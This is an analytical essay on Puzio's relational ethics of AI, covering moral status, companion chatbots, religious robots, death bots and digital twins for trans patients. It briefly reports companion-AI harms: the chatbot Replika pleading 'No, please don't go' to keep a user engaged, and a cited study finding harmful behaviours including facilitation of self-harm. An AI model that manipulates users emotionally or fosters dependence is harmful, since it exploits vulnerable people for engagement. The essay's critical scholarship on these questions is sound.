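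Puzio largely concedes Gellers's point about ecology. Gellers would bring machines into the moral universe through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. Puzio agrees that robot ethics should be ecologically sound as well as eco-relational, and remarks that such an ethics is easier to demand than to develop. Gellers seems right about the original article, which invokes the whole house in which humans, animals and robots live but says little about the mines and power stations that supply the robots. But under his own criterion, a machine could also count as important to its environment because it damages it, which would be a reason to restrict the machine rather than protect it. Gellers has since returned to the moral status of intelligent machines in *Consider the xenobot* (Gellers and Holy-Luczaj 2026).

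### Gatekeeping and the moral circle

By 2026 Puzio's tone had become more combative. "Dangerous gatekeeping", published in *AI and Society*, mocks philosophers' fondness for a ladder of moral worth with humans at the top, a few "higher" animals below them and artificial agents left off it entirely. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a renewed urge to police who counts morally now that AI has arrived.

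This criticism doesn't quite fit the properties approach. Singer holds that equal suffering counts equally, whoever suffers, which doesn't rank species. Some gatekeeping is also unavoidable. When a hospital is on fire, the staff have to carry out the patients before the surgical robots, and they need to be confident that this order is right. Puzio's earlier concession about law and politics allows for such distinctions, but relationality alone doesn't determine where to draw them.

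Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposes almost the opposite of gatekeeping. In *The Moral Circle*, he argues for extending moral consideration to insects, AI systems and other non-humans. As he explains in the Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters? Expanding the Moral Circle with Jeff Sebo* (2026), nobody can currently rule out that they are sentient, and mistakes about who deserves consideration would be extremely harmful, so the case doesn't depend on their being sentient.

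In a response to Sebo's book, Puzio and a co-author object that he doesn't examine closely enough the standpoint from which the circle expands. According to the abstract, Sebo asks which beings matter or might matter. A relational critic can ask who is at the center of the circle, deciding which others to let in. Semplici (2026) questions the circle on different grounds, asking whether entry presupposes some reference to the experience of embodied agency and responsibility.

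Humans have often misjudged beings unlike themselves, so the question about standpoint is worth asking, but Sebo's method is still needed. People are much more likely to love a robot dog than a beetle, so an ethics based on felt relationships would tend to favour the robot. Sebo can tell people to consider the beetle anyway, because it might suffer. Puzio can reply that humans depend on insects whether they like them or not, and the 2024 article counts that dependence as a relation. But people also depend on sewers, and Puzio acknowledges that philosophers must still work out which relations have moral value. Until they do, the approach can't explain why a beetle's moral claim differs from a sewer's.

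### When companies design the relationship

Relational accounts face another difficulty when a company builds one of the partners in the relation. According to the abstract of *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), people often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and social AI raises the risk because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. People therefore need normative grounds beyond the interactions themselves to tell when they are right to ascribe moral status. The abstract focuses mainly on what this means for the status of human beings, and it criticises the relational turn in general without naming Puzio.

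The argument is strongest against the view that appearances in a relationship are enough, which Puzio had already rejected for a related reason. But the eco-relational approach is also vulnerable to it. A companion app that keeps its user up all night shapes an action, much as the surgical robot does, so Puzio needs a standard for calling one entanglement good and the other bad. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which also proposes a relational framework, cites an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts that found six categories of harmful behaviour in companion AI, including facilitation of self-harm. A philosopher can therefore take a relational approach without trusting such products, but the approach doesn't supply the standard for judging them.

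In *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* (2026), Emilia Kaczmarek, an ethicist at the University of Warsaw, asks whether it is safer to grant moral status to too many beings than to too few. She thinks that wrongly denying it to a sentient AI might do more harm, but that wrongly granting it is already doing some. She cites patients whose delusions involve a special relationship with a chatbot. In another case, the chatbot Replika answered "No, please don't go" when a writer told it she had to go because her child was crying.

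Kaczmarek doesn't cite Puzio. In a footnote she sets aside Coeckelbergh's relational view and adopts the standard assumption that moral status depends largely on capacities like feeling pain. So her article doesn't refute the eco-relational approach, and it bears at least as directly on Sebo's precaution. The balance of risks could also shift. Kaczmarek cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, and the chance that they will exist by 2034 at 25%.

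One of her examples does concern relational ethics. Someone who is emotionally attached to an AI, but not to the natural environment, lets the AI take resources from that environment. Puzio has a better answer to this than Coeckelbergh, because people depend on forests and rivers whatever they feel about them. But the answer still requires Puzio to rank dependence above affection.

Kaczmarek also shows how much people can respect in a relationship with a robot without giving the robot moral status. If an elderly man loves his robotic dog, his neighbours have good reason not to smash it, because that would hurt him. They might also think that cruelty to something so lifelike reflects badly on a person. Puzio could reply that this still treats the dog as a mere object and overlooks how it has changed the man's life. The neighbours can accept that it has changed his life and still put his safety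 before the dog's in a fire.

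## How does Puzio apply relational thinking to chatbots, religious robots and digital copies of people?

Puzio (2025) argues in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* that language models are material, even though they seem to have no body, unlike a surgical robot. In her view, philosophers who overlook this ask the wrong questions about whether the models are agents.

### The network behind a chatbot

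Puzio relies on actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour and other sociologists developed in the 1980s to study science and engineering. In this theory, an action results from a network of people and things, and whatever makes a difference to the outcome counts as an actor. One of Latour's examples is the speed bump. A driver slows down outside a school partly to spare the car's suspension, but also because the council ordered a bump, a crew laid it and the concrete is hard, so the driver's decision is only a small part of the explanation.

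Puzio combines the theory with new materialism and distinguishes three ways in which a language model is material. First, people and machines produce it, using chips, electricity and a great deal of labour. Second, it takes concrete form in a device, such as a phone or a kitchen speaker. Third, it affects its users' bodies, for example when someone's body changes after six months on a chatbot's diet plan.

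This moves the discussion from the model and its user to a hidden network that includes workers, large technology companies and the natural environment. Asking only whether ChatGPT has intentions leaves out these workers. In Kenya, for example, an OpenAI contractor paid people less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such content.

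In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) also describe language models as embodied, in their training text and in the computers that run them. But they conclude that the models are not autonomous agents, partly because a model doesn't generate its own goals. Puzio could accept that conclusion, because non-human agency in her sense doesn't require goals. Her account differs from theirs mainly in how much it takes the word "agent" to imply.

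The difference matters when a model does harm. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. Puzio's approach does not support the airline's argument, because it treats the chatbot as one participant among many and directs attention to the company behind it.

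However, as with the surgical robot, finding everyone who contributed doesn't determine who is liable. The airline was responsible because it ran the website and could have checked what its chatbot told people, not because it belonged to the network. A company could even use a network analysis to excuse itself by pointing to everyone else involved. The approach is most useful where one firm trains a model, another builds an app on it and a third supplies the data, because an investigator then has to find out who could have prevented the harm.

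### Persons and roles

*AI and the Disruption of Personhood* addresses whether an AI system could be a person and whether it could be part of someone else's personhood. It is much easier to answer yes to the second question. A man who has lost his memory may depend on a notebook to know what he has promised and to whom. The notebook isn't a person, but a thief who takes it deprives him of more than paper. A chatbot that stores years of someone's plans and conversations might come to play a similar role.

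That wouldn't require a new moral concept, though, because existing ideas about persons can explain why the thief wrongs the man. The argument for disruption is stronger when nobody can tell whose interests are at stake, as with a bot that imitates someone who has died.

Puzio also co-wrote *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) with 61 others, a long paper on how people and AI systems should treat each other. It starts from the observation that people judge behaviour by the relationship it occurs in. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. The paper identifies four functions of relationships (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating) and examines how far each norm applies to a machine that probably feels nothing and never tires.

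In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor but would look like a serious fault in a mental health app, even though the chatbot's inner properties could be the same in both cases.

The paper cites Puzio's 2024 work to support the point that the right way to interact with AI depends on people's aims as well as the system's properties. It has many authors, including Mark Coeckelbergh and Sven Nyholm, so the framework is not Puzio's alone. The framework offers a standard for calling a relationship bad, which the eco-relational approach lacked. By this standard, a tutor who makes a pupil dependent has failed as a tutor. Earp and colleagues also call relationships with AI "layered", because the provider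 shapes them from outside. This creates a difficulty for their standard, since the provider usually chooses the role too. A company can sell the same program as a friend, a coach or entertainment, and each label comes with different duties.

### Robots that pray

In *Robot, let us pray!* (2023), which also appeared in Arabic as *لنُصلِّ أيها الروبوت!* (2025), Puzio follows David Gunkel's approach to robot rights by asking both whether robots can have religious functions and whether they should. About twenty religious robots existed at the time. The German robot BlessU-2 gives blessings in several languages. In Japan, the robot priest Mindar conducts Zen ceremonies, and the humanoid robot Pepper has performed Buddhist funerals for less than a human priest charges.

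Scholars don't agree on a definition of religion, so it is hard to define a religious robot. Puzio therefore looks at practices. If people use a robot to accompany prayer, it has a religious function, regardless of its inner workings. Religions have always used objects and intermediaries, and Puzio lists relics, palm branches, candles and bells from Catholic life, adding that almost anything can be blessed, even weapons. Robots can clearly have religious functions under this definition, but it is broad enough to include loudspeakers too. Whether robots should have such functions is a harder question.

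Puzio answers two objections. The first is that robots lack consciousness, free will and other human properties that religious practice requires. Puzio replies that whether a robot needs these properties depends on the task. A deep conversation about faith may well require certain mental abilities, while reading scripture aloud does not. Sometimes the lack of a mind may help, because people can tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a priest.

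The second objection is that a robot has no religious experiences to share. Puzio responds that nobody can be sure of other people's experiences either, and that it is unclear what counts as a religious experience. This reply is weak because a believer may wonder what a friend felt during prayer but has little reason to wonder what BlessU-2 felt. Puzio adds that robots at least take part in interactions with people and may notice details that humans miss, which is true but doesn't address the objection.

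Catholic teaching would have given Puzio a better answer to the second objection. In an emergency anyone, even an unbaptised person, can validly baptise a child if they intend to do what the Church does. So the Church doesn't require the person baptising to have had religious experiences, but it does require an intention, which today's prayer robots show no sign of having. This is a difficulty for an approach based on practices, which can't entirely ignore the properties of whoever performs them, because some practices have rules about who may do so. Puzio partly allows for this, as she expects Christians to distinguish a robot that reads texts from one that administers sacraments.

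The benefit Puzio emphasizes most is help with existential questions. Hospital patients often ask why they are suffering or what happens after death, and people already put such questions to Alexa. As hospitals use more social robots, someone has to decide whether the robots should stay agnostic or respond to a patient's faith. Puzio also hopes that robots, video links and virtual reality could include people who are too ill to attend a funeral, but warns against giving them only second-class participation. The low price of Pepper's funerals suggests how that could happen, since a parish short of money and priests has a reason to send a robot even when the patient would prefer a human visitor.

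### A critic's reply and a robot in Erfurt

Max Tretter, a theologian in Erlangen, replied to Puzio within weeks. She had chosen a mainly philosophical approach because religions have conflicting views of robots. In *When discussing the desirability of religious robots*, Tretter (2024) points out that philosophers disagree too, and asks what Martin Heidegger and Luciano Floridi would have made of the same robot. His main argument is that anyone planning a religious robot should first consult theologians and believers, who have the relevant expertise, just as anyone planning a surgical robot would consult surgeons and patients. He thinks philosophers can check for manipulation or discrimination, but can't decide for believers whether the benefits are worth having.

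Tretter is right that a list of advantages doesn't settle what a congregation should want. But he moves quickly from what believers think to what theologians think, and the two can differ. A dying woman may want a robot's blessing even if her bishop would forbid it. Non-believers may also have a stake, for example if a care home's only robot starts praying in the common room. Puzio also hadn't neglected theology altogether, having already examined religious robots from a Catholic perspective in *Robot Theology*.

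*A NAO Robot Performing Religious Practices* (Puzio, 2024) describes workshops planned for the Katholikentag, a five-day convention of German Catholics, in Erfurt in May 2024. Puzio, who belonged to the convention's working group on digitisation, was to run the workshops, where visitors could watch a robot, test it and discuss its use in religious practice. The University of Twente lent the robot, a NAO, which is a humanoid 58 centimetres tall and widely used in schools and clinics. The questions included how believers react when a robot takes up religious themes, and whether they can have religious experiences with it.

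The article appeared before the convention, so it contains a plan but no results. Publik-Forum, a Christian magazine, reported that visitors to the Katholikentag were curious about robots in church and other new technology, though the technology had connection problems. That fits what Puzio hoped to find, but curiosity at a convention is weak evidence that people will accept such robots. The visitors were mostly religious people who chose to attend, and few had any experience with robots. A workshop with them can bring up hopes and fears that philosophers hadn't thought of, but it can't show whether a robot would comfort a patient in the fifth week of chemotherapy, when the novelty has worn off.

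Puzio also asks whether a robot that looks female would be allowed to perform fewer ceremonies than one that looks male, since the Catholic Church reserves many roles for men. A workshop could explore this question quite well. Visitors who said yes would be applying a rule about human sex to a machine, which has no sex.

### Red lines

In their 2025 letter to *Nature*, *Red Lines for Religious AI*, Puzio and Tretter respond to a news story about robots and chatbots that perform rituals and support private devotion. They warn of religious or political manipulation, spiritual abuse and dependence, and propose four red lines to reduce these risks. These are meant to be stricter than baseline AI laws and ethical guidelines.

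The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, which is a good reason to want stricter rules. A prayer app might answer every doubt a user confesses by recommending another session. No single session would do much damage, and the user may be grateful for each one, but a good pastor would notice that the user had stopped talking to anyone else.

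Red lines are stricter than the case-by-case judgement in Puzio's 2023 article, but they are also harder to draw across religions. For example, a monk who promises lifelong obedience to an abbot accepts a degree of dependence that would look alarming in an app's customer. Red lines are also hard to enforce. A church can refuse to recommend a chatbot that speaks as Jesus, but the company can sell it without the church's permission.

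### Bots of the dead

Religious communities have even less control over how companies digitally imitate the dead. *When the Digital Continues After Death* (Puzio, 2023) opens with Joshua Barbeau, who used a chatbot service called Project December to imitate his dead fiancée, Jessica. He found comfort in long conversations with the bot. Other companies film people answering questions about their lives so that relatives can later "talk" to a recording. In 2022, Amazon demonstrated Alexa reading a bedtime story in the voice of a child's dead grandmother.

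Digital copies of the dead can reply, unlike letters and videos. Puzio takes this to be the main novelty, and it causes most of the problems. A small child may not understand that the grandmother who reads to them every evening is dead. A company can exploit a family's guilt and longing to raise its prices, and if it goes bankrupt, the family may suffer a "second loss".

Puzio's less familiar point, about truthfulness, is that people's opinions belong to a time and place. A bot that comments on this year's election in a dead woman's voice therefore attributes to her a view she never held. More data wouldn't solve this, because it couldn't show how her views would have changed. A bot that only replays her recorded answers largely avoids the problem, although each answer still needs a date.

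Puzio still sees benefits in digital copies of the dead. Mourners can repeat themselves to a machine without feeling that they are burdening a friend, and people can keep learning from recordings of Holocaust survivors after the last witnesses have died. Puzio also separates this technology from the mind uploading that transhumanists hope for, because the bot represents the dead person and has no consciousness. On this view, deleting the bot wouldn't kill anyone, but it could still make the mourners suffer.

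Puzio discusses religion only briefly in the 2023 article, noting that Christians associate the afterlife with closeness to God, whereas people make and control the digital afterlife. Followers of Shinto, for whom objects can have spirit, might see the technology quite differently, Puzio adds. A later article, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, takes Christian ethics as its main perspective. Puzio observes there that religions long played a central role in death and mourning, and that companies are increasingly taking over. This shift is central to the later article, whereas in the earlier one Puzio treats business interests as one risk among several, alongside consent, deception and psychological effects.

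This is a gain, because mourners can't learn how to let go from consent forms and warning labels. A Christian funeral follows a sequence that ends with handing the dead person over to God, whereas a subscription has no natural end and its seller has a reason to keep it going. Catholics also pray for the dead and ask saints for help without expecting a reply in words, so they already have a way to stay close to the dead without imitating them.

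But churches have also profited from guilt about the dead. In the early sixteenth century, preachers sold indulgences by promising that payment would shorten a dead relative's time in purgatory, and Martin Luther's protest against the trade helped start the Reformation. Christians can draw on this history when they consider the ethics of death bots, but they can't assume that mourners are safe just because a religious institution is in charge.

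### Digital twins and trans patients

Doctors may soon work with digital twins, computer models that represent a living patient's body in real time. They could, for instance, try out a treatment on the model first. In *Digital twins for trans people in healthcare* (2025), Puzio and Jose Luis Guerrero Quiñones argue that such a twin both represents the patient's body and produces a specific body. In a follow-up piece, they add that the twin strongly influences patients' gender identity, their understanding of themselves and their experience of their bodies.

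An everyday medical calculation makes the word "produces" easier to accept, even though a model on a server doesn't grow tissue. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the amount of creatinine in the blood, and the standard formula also uses the patient's sex. For a 40-year-old with one milligram of creatinine per decilitre, it gives a value of about 98 for a man and 73 for a woman. A trans man who has taken testosterone for years may have gained muscle, which raises creatinine, so neither the male nor the female setting is certain to be accurate for him. The setting chosen determines whether the same blood sample is read as a sign of healthy or slightly weak kidneys, and it may change the dose of a drug.

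A twin would contain many such choices. It would also affect the body it models, because a doctor who adjusts hormones based on the twin's forecast changes the patient, and the twin then updates from the result. If its designers assumed that every transition aims at a typical male or female body, the forecasts could steer patients towards that body, even those who want something else. Puzio described the same kind of entanglement with smartwatches, but a twin would also influence what doctors prescribe.

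The training data make this worse. According to *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis*, an article on clinical trials, developers often train patient twins on data that come mostly from white men. A trans woman's twin might then be based on little data from women and even less from trans people.

Puzio and Guerrero Quiñones propose a framework for developing and using digital twins for trans patients. Their thesis implies that separate entries for organs, hormone levels and past operations should replace a single field for sex, since most predictions depend on these details. It also implies that patients should be able to state what they want from treatment, and that the twin should show when it has too little data to make a forecast. Access needs strict limits as well, because a detailed model of someone's body can reveal that they are trans to people they haven't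 told.

Adding more categories may not be enough. In a 2026 article on sex robots, Puzio and van der Horst go beyond the usual proposal to offer more genders, ages and body shapes. They ask what else it could mean to "queer" the technology, that is, to question the norms of gender and sexuality built into it. For digital twins, similar questioning would mean asking who decided that a body should match a type at all. Puzio and van der Horst have also replied to a commentary on their article by Hayate Shimizu and Masaki Ooka, which discusses relational selfhood and design risks.

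Designers can take this only so far in medicine. A trans man who still has a cervix can get cervical cancer, and a digital twin that left the cervix out to respect his identity would endanger him. So the twin also has to represent the body correctly, and Puzio and Guerrero Quiñones's word "merely" allows for that. A well-designed twin would remind him about cervical screening without listing him as a woman.
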